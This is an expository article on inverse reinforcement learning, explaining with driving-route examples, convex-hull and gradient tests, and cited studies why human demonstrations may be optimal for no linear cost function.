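# Why Human Demonstrations May Not Be Optimal for Any Linear Cost Function, and What This Does to Inverse Reinforcement Learning

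## Inferring a cost function from demonstrated trajectories

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a cost function from a person's observed behaviour, assuming that the person was trying to keep that cost low. Control theorists call nearly the same problem inverse optimal control. One application is an automated car that drives the way its owner does. In 2015 Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard tried this for highway driving by describing a driver's style as a weighted sum of measurable quantities, such as acceleration, and fitting the weights to recorded drives. The optimal trajectories under the fitted weights still differed from the driver's own. One of the two reasons they gave was that a human trajectory may not be optimal for any choice of weights. If so, further tuning of the weights cannot eliminate the difference.

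A trajectory r is a complete path of positions or states over time, and a demonstration is a trajectory that the demonstrator produced. A feature is a function that assigns a number to a trajectory, such as its total squared acceleration, and f(r) is the vector of all the features. A linear cost function is a weighted sum of the features, θ·f(r), where θ is the vector of weights. It is linear in the weights, but the features can be nonlinear functions of the trajectory. Most of the literature uses rewards to maximise instead of costs to minimise, and a linear reward is a linear cost with its sign flipped. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. One policy can produce many trajectories because the traffic differs from one drive to the next.

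In a toy example, a car comes up behind a slow lorry and can follow one of four trajectories. The units are arbitrary, and each pair of weights lists acceleration first and delay second.

| Trajectory | Squared acceleration | Delay | Cost, weights (1, 1) | Cost, weights (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake and follow | 2 | 10 | 12 | 32 |
| Overtake gently | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Overtake sharply | 9 | 1 | 10 | 12 |
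| Start to overtake, hesitate, then go | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

A driver who weights acceleration and delay equally should overtake gently, and one who weights delay three times as heavily as acceleration should overtake sharply. IRL infers the weights from the trajectory. If a driver overtakes gently and is minimising a cost of this form with positive weights, the weight on acceleration must be between 0.6 and 3 times the weight on delay.

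### Why the cost is a weighted sum

Ng and Russell (2000) set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* both to let a machine learn a skill from someone who has it and to find out what a natural system is optimising. They argued for learning a reward instead of copying the actions on the grounds that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted by Jordan Alexander (2018) in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

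Ng and Russell could give every state its own reward when the set of states was small and finite. They could not do this for a very large or infinite set, so they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of chosen functions of the state. This also kept the computation easy, because the value of a policy is then linear in the weights and linear programming can find them. Skanda Vaidyanath's review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that weighted sums cannot express every reward, so Ng and Russell relaxed the requirement that the observed policy be optimal. They thus allowed for the possibility that no weighted sum fits in the same paper, which came near the start of the field. Their method tolerates states in which some other action looks better than the observed one, but counts each such shortfall double.

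*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as its main example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, lane choice and other factors. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but neither believed they could write down the exact trade-off. They reported that engineers mostly tweaked such rewards by hand until the behaviour looked right. Replaying a recorded drive would not work either, because the pattern of traffic is different each time. But the weights a demonstrator places on these factors carry over to new traffic and roads, at least if the demonstrator's trade-offs stay the same there.

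*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) is the clearest example of how much a few weights can cover. The researchers had over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh cab drivers, on a road network of more than 300,000 segments. They described every route by 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns, and learned one set of weights for all trips, whatever the destination. The result is easy to interpret because they converted the learned costs of turns and road types into seconds of driving. A neural network fitted to the same traces would be harder to interpret. Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, still give compactness and interpretability as reasons to prefer a weighted sum over learned neural features.

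### Feature matching and its guarantee

Fitting the weights requires a criterion, and the one Abbeel and Ng proposed is feature matching. Let f̄ be the average feature vector of the demonstrations. A policy has an average of its own, the feature expectation E[f(r)], taken over the trajectories it produces. Feature matching looks for weights whose resulting behaviour satisfies E[f(r)] = f̄. The attraction is a guarantee that, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) show in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, needs nothing beyond linearity. For any weights θ whatever:

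expected cost of the policy = E[θ·f(r)] = θ·E[f(r)]

average cost of the demonstrations = θ·f̄

If the features match, the two right-hand sides are equal, so the policy does exactly as well as the demonstrator under every linear cost over those features. This includes the demonstrator's true cost, which we don't need to know. If the two feature vectors are only within distance ε of each other, and the weight vector has length at most 1, the costs differ by at most ε.

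Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and finds the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms it by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the collection, and finds new weights that maximize the demonstrator's margin over every policy collected so far. It stops when that margin falls below ε. Some random mixture of the collected policies, in which one policy is picked at the start of the drive and followed throughout, then has features within ε of the demonstrator's.

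Abbeel and Ng tried this in a simple driving simulator with 15 features, using two minutes of demonstration for each of five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous. The learned driving looked like the demonstrated style in every case, but the numbers matched more closely for some styles than for others. The "nice" demonstrator and the learned policy both spent 60% of the time in the right lane. The "nasty" demonstrator, who was trying to hit other cars, spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, compared with 32% for the learned policy. Abbeel and Ng picked each policy by inspection instead of mixing policies, so the guarantee for the mixture did not cover the chosen policies.

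The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. It does not require a good demonstrator: Abbeel and Ng assume someone who tries to optimise a reward "without necessarily succeeding", and a policy that matches a clumsy driver's features incurs a clumsy driver's cost. Nor does equal cost mean similar behaviour. Take the hesitating driver in the table, with features (5, 5). A policy that brakes, overtakes gently and overtakes sharply, each a third of the time, has the feature expectation (5, 5) as well. It matches perfectly and never once hesitates. Ziebart and colleagues point out that matching a suboptimal demonstrator requires mixtures like this one, and that many different mixtures will do. (Their maximum entropy model, in which costlier trajectories are rarer but possible, is a way of choosing among them.)

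The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that the demonstrator's true cost is linear in the chosen features. If a driver also cares about something that no feature records, two policies can match on every feature and still differ in what the driver cares about. Abbeel and Ng show that when the true reward is a weighted sum of the features plus a leftover term, the loss is at most a constant multiple of that term's largest value. This is reassuring if the term is small, but there is usually no way to tell in advance whether it is. Baimukashev and colleagues, who note that good features are not known in general, had a program learn to balance a pole on a cart from the same 200 demonstrations with different sets of features. Out of a possible 500, the learned policy scored 8 with the raw state variables as features, 93 with features picked by hand, and 455 with features that their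 selection method chose from simple polynomials.

The other assumption is that one can compute the two averages. The accuracy of the demonstrator's average depends on the number of demonstrations, and Abbeel and Ng prove a bound on how many suffice. For 15 features, 95% confidence and an average loss of at most 0.1 per step (on a scale where rewards reach 1), the bound is roughly 19,000 demonstrations. Their simulator experiment used only one demonstration per style, and in their grid-world tests a handful were enough to come close to the demonstrator's performance, so typical problems seem to need far fewer than the bound.

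The policy's average is harder to compute. The number of possible routes through a road network grows exponentially with their length, and Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing them only because a network of discrete segments allows a step-by-step recursion. A car's path within its lane is continuous, so the average is over infinitely many trajectories, and there is usually no formula for it. The 2015 highway study therefore used the single most likely trajectory in place of the average.

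### Ambiguity, no explanation and approximate fit

A weight vector strictly explains a demonstration if no feasible trajectory has a lower cost under it. Three claims are easy to confuse: that many weight vectors explain the demonstration, that none do, and that the one a method has found explains it only approximately.

The most discussed problem in the IRL literature is ambiguity, meaning that many cost functions can explain the same demonstrations. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that Russell had remarked on it by 1998, and it persists even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. For the gentle overtaker above, every ratio of weights from 0.6 to 3 fits. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling all the weights changes no decision. But Gleave and Toyer point out that other differences do change the best policy, perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached,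 which are the states for which one wanted a transferable cost. The extreme case is the all-zero weight vector, under which every trajectory has zero cost and every demonstration is optimal. The claim that no linear cost explains a demonstration therefore has to mean no linear cost other than zero.

No nonzero weights make the hesitating driver's trajectory optimal. Its feature values, (5, 5), are the average of the other three rows, so under any weights, including negative ones, its cost is the average of the other three costs. At least one of those costs is therefore strictly lower, unless all three are equal, which happens only when the weights are all zero.

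Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, prove a general result of this kind for policies. In the states the demonstrator visits, they compare the features of the actions taken with those of the actions not taken. If no hyperplane separates the two groups at any step, the only linear reward that makes the demonstrator optimal is zero everywhere. They add that if the reward need not be linear in the given features, a variety of rewards can explain any deterministic policy. The linear restriction keeps the weights few and readable, but it also makes it possible that no nonzero weights fit.

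The natural measure of approximate fit is the suboptimality gap, which is the cost of the demonstration minus the lowest cost attainable under the same weights. At equal weights, the hesitating driver's cost is 10 and the lowest possible is 8, so the gap is 2. Lazzati and colleagues define the same quantity for rewards and illustrate it with someone who slightly prefers a muffin to cake, detests vegetable soup, and so always eats the muffin. A reward that puts cake slightly above the muffin leaves a gap of 0.01. One that puts soup on top and the muffin and cake level at the bottom leaves a gap of 2. A test that requires exact optimality rejects both, although the first is nearly right. But a small gap is weak evidence by itself, because an approximate explanation can be just as ambiguous as an exact one. A third reward, which puts soup slightly above the muffin and cake far below, also has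 a gap of 0.01, even though it ranks soup and cake the wrong way round.

Recent theory has begun to allow for suboptimal demonstrations. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) defines the set of admissible rewards both for an optimal demonstrator and for one whose shortfall lies within a known range. The second definition is useful only if someone can supply that range.

Reducing ambiguity can also leave no reward that explains the demonstrations. One can, for instance, require the demonstration to beat every alternative by a clear margin, but Ziebart and colleagues observe that "quite frequently" no single reward then meets the requirement, either because the demonstrator is imperfect or because the planner's model leaves out part of the situation. More data can have a similar effect. Suppose the driver in the toy case overtakes gently on Monday, which is optimal for any ratio from 0.6 to 3. On Tuesday,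 behind an identical lorry, the driver overtakes sharply, and only a ratio of exactly 0.6 makes both days optimal. On Wednesday the driver brakes and follows, which needs a ratio of at least 3, so no weights make all three days optimal. The average features over those days are (5, 5), the same as the hesitating driver's, so feature matching cannot distinguish the two drivers.

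## Testing whether any linear cost makes a trajectory optimal

No weights make the hesitating driver optimal, because that trajectory's features are an average of three other trajectories' features. The same reasoning gives a test for any demonstration. Treat each feasible trajectory r as a point whose coordinates are its features f(r). A demonstration r* is optimal for the weights θ if

θ·f(r*) ≤ θ·f(r) for every feasible trajectory r.

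With two features, you can do the test by plotting each trajectory as a point and using a ruler. Trajectories with equal cost under θ lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the ratio of the weights. If you place the ruler parallel to that line, on the lower-cost side of all the points, and slide it towards them without turning it, the first point it touches is the optimal trajectory for those weights. A demonstration that the ruler never touches first, at any angle, is not optimal for any weights.

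If each trajectory's feature values are plotted as a point, a trajectory can be optimal for a linear cost with nonzero weights only if its point lies on the boundary of the convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of the points. A point in the interior is an average of points that surround it on every side, so some of those have a lower cost whatever the nonzero weights. Every boundary point has a line through it (a hyperplane, if there are more than two features) with the whole hull on one side. The direction perpendicular to that line, pointing toward the hull, gives weights that make the point optimal.

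Redundant features make the test trivial. Suppose the features of a route are its motorway miles, its other miles and its total miles. Weights of 1, 1 and −1 give every route a cost of zero, so every route is optimal, just as it would be with all-zero weights. Passing the test is informative only if the analyst first drops one of the three features.

### Four routes across town

Suppose a driver can take one of four routes, with time and risk in arbitrary units. The weights in the table list time first.

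| Route | Time | Risk | Cost, weights (0.25, 0.75) | Cost, weights (0.5, 0.5) | Cost, weights (0.75, 0.25) | Cost, weights (−0.5, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | −3 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | −3 |
| C | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | −3.5 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | −6 |

The driver takes C, but no positive weights make C the lowest-cost route. This is true even though no other route beats C on both time and risk. A is faster but riskier, B is safer but slower, and D is worse on both counts. If the weights are scaled to (w, 1 − w), C costs 3.5 whatever w is. A costs 5 − 4w, which is at most 3 when w is 0.5 or more, and B costs 1 + 4w, which is at most 3 when w is 0.5 or less. So A or B always costs at least 0.5 less than C, and the suboptimality gap is exactly 0.5 when the weights are equal.

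Finding the smallest gap is easy here and fairly easy with more features. Botros, Sadeghi and colleagues (2022), in *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems*, prove that the lowest attainable cost is a concave function of the weights, since it is the minimum of many linear functions. In the example it rises from 1 at w = 0 to 3 at w = 0.5 and falls back to 1. The demonstration's cost is linear in the weights, so the gap between the two is convex, and a downhill search from any starting weights will reach its minimum. A gap of 0.5 has no meaning by itself, because weights that sum to 2 would double it and measuring risk in different units would also change it.

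Allowing negative weights doesn't make C optimal either, unless both weights are zero. C's features are 5/12 of A's plus 5/12 of B's plus 1/6 of D's, so C lies inside the triangle ABD and can be optimal only if A, B and D all cost the same. A and B cost the same only if the two weights are equal, and D then costs twice as much as either unless both weights are zero.

Without D, C would be a corner of the hull, and the weights (−0.5, −0.5) would make it optimal. Those weights would mean that the person wants to lose time and run risks, the opposite of any plausible preference. An analyst who allows weights of either sign therefore needs to include bad alternatives such as D, because only D rules out this explanation.

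Requiring non-negative weights removes this dependence, and it makes sense whenever everyone agrees that less of each feature is better. The demonstration must then lie on the low-cost side of the hull. One can check this by adding to the hull every point that is worse than some point already in it. *Grouping Strategies on Two-Phase Methods for Bi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) defines this enlarged set for two features and states that points in its interior are not optimal for any positive weights, while every unbeaten point on its boundary is optimal for some. *The Bi-objective Electric Autonomous Dial-a-Ride Problem* (2025) states that, for any number of features, the unbeaten points that are not optimal for any weights lie in the interior. D now makes no difference, because the enlarged set contains it anyway.

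The boundary has two awkward cases. A route with features (3, 3) would lie on the line from A to B, so it would be optimal only for equal weights, where it ties with A and B. It passes the test, but a planner that uses those weights may never choose it. A route with features (1, 9) would be optimal if risk had zero weight, although A is just as fast and much safer. This route passes the test only if weights may be zero, and *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2026) notes that the literature uses several conflicting definitions.

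A driver who tosses a coin between A and B has average features (3, 3), a point in the hull that is better than C on both counts. Over many trips, C is therefore a poor choice for anyone who cares only about average time and average risk, even though no single route beats it on both counts. A policy that matches C's features without ever taking C must take D, the worst route available, one time in six.

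### Reasonable trade-offs that no weights select

C is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. It fails the test because its driver made a trade-off that a weighted sum cannot represent. The hesitating driver's trajectory, with features (5, 5), also fails the test, but it isn't Pareto-optimal. Overtaking gently, with features (4, 4), would have been better on every feature under consideration.

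This limitation is well known in multi-objective optimisation, where good trade-offs are usually sought by repeatedly minimising a weighted sum with different weights. *ParetoChat* (2026) credits this method to Zadeh in 1963 and uses the standard term "unsupported" for points it misses, such as C. IRL uses the same weighted sum but works backwards from the chosen point to the weights, so it cannot explain a demonstration that the method cannot reach. *Biobjective optimization with M-convex functions* (2025) notes that the number of unsupported points in combinatorial problems may grow exponentially with the size of the problem, so they need not be rare.

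They also turn up in simple robot planning. Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, planned paths from a fixed start to a fixed goal around two obstacles, trading off length against closeness to the obstacles. Weighted sums produced only a small subset of the Pareto-optimal paths. A finer grid of weights would not have helped, because the missing paths lie where the Pareto front (the curve of best available trade-offs) bends inwards, as it does at C. (A cost that takes the largest weighted feature instead of the sum can select them.)

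Wilde and colleagues attribute the problem to non-convex costs. A function is convex if its value halfway between two trajectories is never above the average of its values at the two. Closeness to an obstacle is not convex when a robot can pass on either side, because the path halfway between a safe path on the left and a safe path on the right runs into the obstacle. Their formal proposition, that weighted sums miss some Pareto-optimal trajectory whenever any cost is non-convex, is too strong. If two features are identical, for example, the best trade-off is a single point and any weights will find it, even if the features are non-convex. Non-convexity makes it possible for weighted sums to miss trajectories, so one has to check whether they do.

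*Scalable Unsupervised Multi-Criteria Trajectory Segmentation and Driving Preference Mining* (Barth and Jepsen, 2020) ran this test on 1,306,392 car trips recorded in Denmark between 2012 and 2014. It described each route by travel time, congestion, crowdedness of the surroundings and number of intersections, and looked for non-negative weights that made the driver's route the lowest-cost way to its destination. Every alternative route gives one inequality on the weights, but there are far too many routes to list, so the method starts with some weights and finds the lowest-cost route under them with an ordinary shortest-path algorithm. If that route has a lower cost than the driver's, the method adds the corresponding inequality, finds new weights and tries again. It stops when the driver's route has the lowest cost or when no weights satisfy all the inequalities.

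Only 590,251 trips, or 45%, passed the test. The other 55% may still have been close to optimal, because the test doesn't measure how far a trip is from optimal. The test is also harder to pass on longer trips, because every part of an optimal route must itself be optimal, so one odd detour is enough to make the whole trip fail.

Barth and Jepsen suggest that trips fail the test because drivers change their preferences or destination on the way, or because the recorded road costs are inaccurate. They have some evidence about destinations. They joined consecutive trips by the same car, which gave 190,199 longer trips with known stops of 3 to 33 minutes, and cut each into the fewest pieces that pass the test separately. A cut fell exactly on 58% of the known stops and within two road segments of more than 80% of them, so intermediate stops are clearly one cause. But the trips they used to compare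 methods had 2.4 cuts for every known stop. Some of the extra cuts mark real but unlabelled events, such as a detour to a petrol station, and it's unclear how many of the rest reflect errors in the costs.

### The gradient test for smooth trajectories

There is no list of alternatives to a continuous path, but one can check whether a small change would lower the cost. Suppose n numbers describe the trajectory. The gradient of a feature, ∇f_i, is the list of that feature's rates of change with respect to those n numbers. If r* is optimal for θ and touches no constraints, then with m features

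θ_1∇f_1(r*) + θ_2∇f_2(r*) + … + θ_m∇f_m(r*) = 0.

If the weighted sum of the gradients were not zero, a small step in the opposite direction would lower the cost. The gradients are known once the trajectory is known, so setting the sum to zero gives n linear equations in the m unknown weights. Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022) point out in *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions for Inverse Optimal Control* that a linear program can decide whether non-negative weights solve these equations.

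Hamada, Hayano and colleagues (2019), in *Topology of Pareto sets of strongly convex problems*, prove that three properties are equivalent when there are no constraints and the features are strongly convex (roughly, they curve upwards at least as steeply as some fixed parabola in every direction): the trajectory is Pareto-optimal, some non-negative weights make the gradients cancel, and the trajectory is the unique minimum for those weights. So if no non-negative weights make a demonstration optimal, the driver could have improved on some feature without doing worse on any other. Cases like C cannot occur under these assumptions. They need a non-convex feature, such as closeness to another car, or a restricted set of alternatives, such as a road network.

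In their 2015 highway study, Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard used nine features and represented a trajectory as a spline, a smooth curve made of segments that meet at control points. The car's current state fixes the first control point. Each later one adds six free numbers: position, velocity and acceleration in each of two directions. Five segments therefore give 30 free numbers, with one equation for each. Nine weights have only eight independent ratios, so there are 30 equations in eight unknowns. Doubling the number of segments would give 60 equations in the same eight unknowns.

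Thirty equations in eight unknowns have a solution only for special trajectories. With strongly convex features, each choice of weights determines exactly one optimal trajectory, and Hamada and colleagues show that this trajectory changes smoothly with the weights. The weight ratios fill an eight-dimensional region, and a smooth map cannot increase the number of dimensions, so the optimal trajectories form a set of at most eight dimensions inside a 30-dimensional space. With two features, there would be one ratio, and the optimal trajectories would form a curve.

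Suppose, for example, that each of the nine features is the squared distance from its own ideal trajectory p_i, and that the weights are scaled to sum to 1. Setting the weighted sum of gradients to zero gives the optimal trajectory r = θ_1p_1 + … + θ_9p_9. If the weights are non-negative, the optimal trajectories are exactly the weighted averages of the nine ideals, so any other trajectory a driver takes is not optimal for any choice of non-negative weights.

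Driving features are not all convex, but the count does not depend on convexity. Hamada and colleagues use a general result about typical smooth features. The trajectories at which the gradients of m features in n dimensions are linearly dependent form a set with n − m + 1 fewer dimensions than the whole space. For 30 numbers and nine features, that is 22 fewer, which leaves eight. This set includes every trajectory that passes the gradient test for weights of either sign, so the optimal trajectories cannot fill more than eight dimensions either. "Typical" means that if one adds a randomly chosen linear function to each feature, the result holds with probability 1. The exceptions include costs that are completely flat in some direction, which have many minima for the same weights. For example, if a driver cares only about staying 50 metres from other cars, every trajectory on an empty road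 is optimal.

A human trajectory almost always fails the exact test. The set of optimal trajectories has eight dimensions in a space of 30, so it has zero volume, just as a line has zero area in a plane. Even if a driver followed an optimal trajectory perfectly, the recording would fail once measurement error moved it slightly off the set. These errors can be substantial, and Bečanović and colleagues mention errors of several degrees in hip angles during ordinary walking. Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard's remark that a human trajectory may be optimal for no weights is therefore true of nearly every recorded trajectory, and it isn't very informative until someone measures the distance to the nearest optimal one.

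The dimension count also implies that if a smooth demonstration did pass the exact test, most of the ambiguity that IRL is known for would disappear. Hamada and colleagues show that, for smooth trajectories, strongly convex features typically assign exactly one weight vector, up to scale, to each optimal trajectory, provided that n − 2m + 4 is positive. For 30 numbers and nine features, this value is 16. They also construct an exception, with three features of three variables, in which every weight vector on a line selects the same point, but tilting one feature slightly removes the coincidence. In discrete problems, demonstrations pass the test more easily but reveal less about the weights, because many weights can explain the same route when there are only a few to choose from. Route A, for example, is optimal for every w of 0.5 or more.

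### Active constraints and local optima

The gradient condition changes when the demonstration touches a constraint, such as a speed limit or the edge of the road. Suppose a driver chooses only a speed v, in km/h. One feature is (v − 100)², which measures fuel and comfort, and the other is (v − 160)², which measures lateness. A driver who weights them equally would prefer to drive at 130, but drives at 120 to obey a speed limit of 120. An analyst who forgets the limit solves the gradient equation at 120 and concludes that the driver weights comfort twice as heavily as lateness. Including the limit shows only that comfort has at most twice the weight of lateness, which is true but less informative.

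The mistake is worse with a limit of 90. If we leave the limit out, no non-negative weights make 90 the best speed, because every weighted compromise lies between 100 and 160. Weights of 7 and −1 make 90 the best speed, but they describe someone who wants to be late. With the limit included, all non-negative weights explain the driver's speed, so we can't learn from the speed which of them the driver has.

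The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions generalize the test to problems with constraints. The weighted sum of feature gradients no longer has to be zero, but the gradients of the constraints that the trajectory touches must be able to cancel it, each with a multiplier that is non-negative if the constraint is an inequality. Bečanović and colleagues show with a two-variable example that constraints can create new optimal points along the edge of the feasible region, in addition to any feasible unconstrained optima. A test that leaves out the constraints can therefore reject a demonstration that was optimal for the person who made it.

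Constraints also make the test easier to pass. If a trajectory touches p independent constraints, it can move only in the remaining 30 − p directions, and only those directions give equations for the weights. Four active constraints leave 26 equations in eight ratios, still far too many for an arbitrary trajectory to satisfy. With 22 or more active constraints, the equations would no longer outnumber the ratios, but the multipliers would still need the right signs. Choosing among a few fixed routes is similar to the extreme case, in which no small changes are possible.

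Another weakness of the gradient test is that it only covers small changes. The gradients also cancel at a local minimum that is worse than some distant alternative, at a maximum, and at a saddle point, where the cost rises in some directions and falls in others. Bečanović and colleagues propose checking the second derivatives when the features are not convex. This excludes maxima and saddle points, but a local minimum still passes. Suppose A, B and C are three separate roads, and the driver on C steers along it as well as anyone could. No small adjustment improves the drive, so it can pass the gradient test, but it fails the hull test, which compares it with A and B.

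The appropriate test depends on what the analyst wants to know. A lower-cost path on the other side of the obstacle may not matter if the question is how someone trades smoothness against speed within a manoeuvre. It does matter if the weights will later be used in a planner that compares both sides, because the planner will switch sides.

### Several demonstrations, one set of weights

IRL normally fits one θ to many demonstrations. For each demonstration, the weights that make it optimal form a cone, a set that contains every positive multiple of each of its members. A nonzero θ makes every demonstration optimal only if it lies in all of their cones. No such θ exists for the driver behind the lorry, who chose differently on three days.

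The same can happen when the available choices differ. Suppose the driver in the four-route example takes A on Monday, which requires a w of at least 0.5. On Tuesday, in another town, the driver chooses route F, with features (4, 5), over route E, with features (2, 6). E costs 6 − 4w and F costs 5 − w, so choosing F requires a w of at most 1/3. The driver accepted four extra units of risk on Monday to save four units of time, but on Tuesday accepted two extra units of time to avoid one unit of risk.

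Adding up the features of the two days lets us apply the hull test again. The driver's total is (5, 10). A followed by E totals (3, 11), and B followed by E totals (7, 7). The point halfway between them is (5, 9), which has less risk for the same time, so the driver's total lies in the interior of the enlarged hull. But no single plan for the two days beats (5, 10) on both counts. The pair of choices is therefore another Pareto-optimal trade-off that no weighted sum selects, even though each choice is optimal by itself for some weights. This means that testing for a linear cost can't distinguish inconsistency between trips from a bend in the Pareto front.

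For smooth trajectories, the number of equations grows in proportion to the data, while the number of unknowns stays fixed. Ten demonstrations with 30 numbers each give 300 equations for the same eight ratios. Barth and Jepsen's test, which 45% of the Danish trips passed, was easier because it let each trip have its own weights. Requiring one set of weights for all of a driver's trips could have lowered that figure but not raised it.

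### Dependence on the features

The test's result depends on the chosen features. Abbeel and Ng assume that the features are known. Without that assumption, any demonstration can be made to pass by adding a suitable feature. For example, a third feature could be 0 for route C and 1 for the other three routes. With weights of 0.5 on time and risk and t on the new feature, C still costs 3.5, while A and B cost 3 + t. Any t above 0.5 makes C the unique optimum.

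In another town, where C does not exist, the added feature equals 1 for every route and has no effect on the choice. The feature makes the fit exact, but the demonstration then gives no information about the weights on time and risk, because with a large enough t, C is optimal whatever those weights are.

Less artificial features can have a similar effect if there are enough of them. Each additional independent feature adds one ratio to the eight. With 31 features there are 30 ratios for the 30 equations, so weights that make the gradients cancel exist for any trajectory. However, some of these weights may be negative, and the trajectory may not be a minimum.

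In the Danish data, the number of intersections is a feature that makes the test easy to pass. Some road segments are worse than a detour in travel time, congestion and crowdedness alike, so a trip that includes one cannot be split into pieces that pass the test on those three criteria. Counting intersections solves this, because a single segment always has fewer intersections than any detour. Using travel time alone, Barth and Jepsen could cut 58% of the joined trips into optimal pieces. Using the number of intersections alone, they could cut all of them, once they had removed loops such as circuits of a car park. But on the trips that every criterion could handle, the intersection count needed 4.4 cuts for each known stop, compared with 2.8 for travel time, so it was worse at describing what drivers were doing.

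A failure alone does not show which assumption is wrong, because the test checks the features, the constraints, the list of alternatives and the driver's consistency all at once. Bečanović and colleagues treat a large distance from the optimal set as evidence against the features and recommend redesigning them, whereas Barth and Jepsen look for a change of mind partway through the trip. Testing a new feature in new situations can help. The weight fitted on some trips should improve predictions on others if the feature reflects something the driver cares about, but not if it merely marks the demonstrated path.

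## Missing features and preferences that no weighted sum expresses

A driver changing lanes may leave a large gap so that the car behind does not have to brake. If the cost function covers only the merging driver's own speed, comfort and safety, the manoeuvre looks wasteful, and IRL will distort the weights on those features to explain it. The obvious remedy is to add a feature for the following car's braking and check whether it improves predictions of other drivers' lane changes.

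Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, did this for courtesy. They defined the inconvenience that a merging car causes as

max(0, other driver's cost − other driver's cost in the alternative).

The alternative can be a road without the merging car, a merging car that does everything it can to help, or one that carries on as before. Because the feature is cut off at zero, a driver gets no credit for making someone better off than in the alternative. Computing the feature requires the other driver's cost function, which Sun and colleagues assume is known.

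Sun and colleagues took 153 left lane changes on Interstate 80 in California from NGSIM, a public collection of vehicle trajectories recorded by cameras above US highways. They used 100 to fit the weights and 53 to test them. One cost had features for speed, jerk (the rate of change of acceleration), steering rate, distance to the target lane and closeness to other cars. The other had the same features plus courtesy. On the test set, the trajectories planned with courtesy were closer to the human ones and left more room for the car behind. Sun and colleagues call the improvement significant, but they plot the errors without stating an average.

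Adding courtesy also changed the other weights. Without it, the weight on speed was 36 times the weight on jerk, and with it, the weight on jerk was about 340 times the weight on speed. Neither ratio means much alone because the two features have different units, but a shift by a factor of about 12,000 is meaningful. Either the missing feature had badly distorted the original weights, or very different weights fit the data about equally well. In both cases, it would have been a mistake to read the original weights as the drivers' preferences.

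### Unpredictable neighbours

Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig, in *Does Unpredictability Influence Driving Behavior?*, used the same design to test whether drivers keep away from erratic cars. To measure how unpredictable each neighbouring car was, they ran an existing trajectory predictor on it and calculated the forecast error over the previous 0.2 seconds. The baseline cost had five features, and the extended cost added two that penalise closeness to the cars ahead and behind more heavily when those cars are unpredictable.

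On seven test sets from two US highways and a German collection, the baseline's average error ranged from 3.2 to 6.1 metres. The extra features reduced it by 1% to 14%, with a weighted average of 5.9%. The largest reduction was from 6.12 to 5.27 metres, so the absence of these two features didn't cause most of the mismatch.

Samavi and colleagues raise the objection that almost any additional feature might have improved their fit. Their use of separate test data partly answers it, and so does the form of the features. If a neighbouring car is perfectly predictable, the new features are identical to two of the old ones, so they add no flexibility in ordinary traffic. However, unpredictable cars are often accelerating or changing lanes, and drivers may be reacting directly to those manoeuvres. Adding a feature for the neighbour's acceleration instead could test this.

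An earlier version of the work, Samavi's (2021) thesis *Accounting for Unpredictability in Autonomous Driving Behaviour*, gives more reason for caution. It reports "modest improvements" of about 4% to 7% on the training data, depending on how Samavi grouped the lane changes. These averages leave out every group in which the fitted weight on unpredictability was practically zero. When Samavi divided the data by highway, congestion and lane, the weight was practically zero in 12 of 24 groups. Counting those groups as no improvement would reduce the average from 6.8% to a little under 4%. The weight was also zero when Samavi fitted all the Interstate 80 training data together.

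### Information missing from the recording

Sometimes the analyst has the right features but lacks information that the person had. A driver may brake for a pedestrian whom the sensors missed. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Suppose doctors correctly give treatment A to the 25% of patients who have low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the dataset omits blood pressure, an analyst using IRL may conclude that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions were wrong. A non-linear cost would not help, because no function of the recorded data can make A the only best choice for some patients and B the only best choice for others with identical records.

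Benac and colleagues estimate how much information would have to be missing for the doctors' decisions to have been good ones. They fit a single reward to all the patients, hold it fixed, and then look for the smallest adjustments for each patient that account for the decisions it leaves unexplained. They have to penalise large adjustments because large enough ones could explain any sequence of treatments. The method does not recover the missing information, and they assume that the doctors chose well. Someone who trusts the records more than the doctors could interpret the same adjustments as a measure of the doctors' error.

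### Selecting features automatically

An analyst who doesn't know which features matter can generate many candidates and let a program choose among them. Baimukashev and colleagues start with every state variable and every product of two of them, including squares. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, where their selected features did well, four state variables give 14 candidates. Matching the averages of all 14 means matching the mean and covariance of the states that the demonstrator visits.

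The selection rule comes from the maximum entropy model, in which the logarithm of a trajectory's probability is a weighted sum of its features plus a constant. A useful feature should therefore correlate with that logarithm. The program estimates each trajectory's probability from how often the demonstrations visit similar states, scores each candidate feature by its correlation, and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

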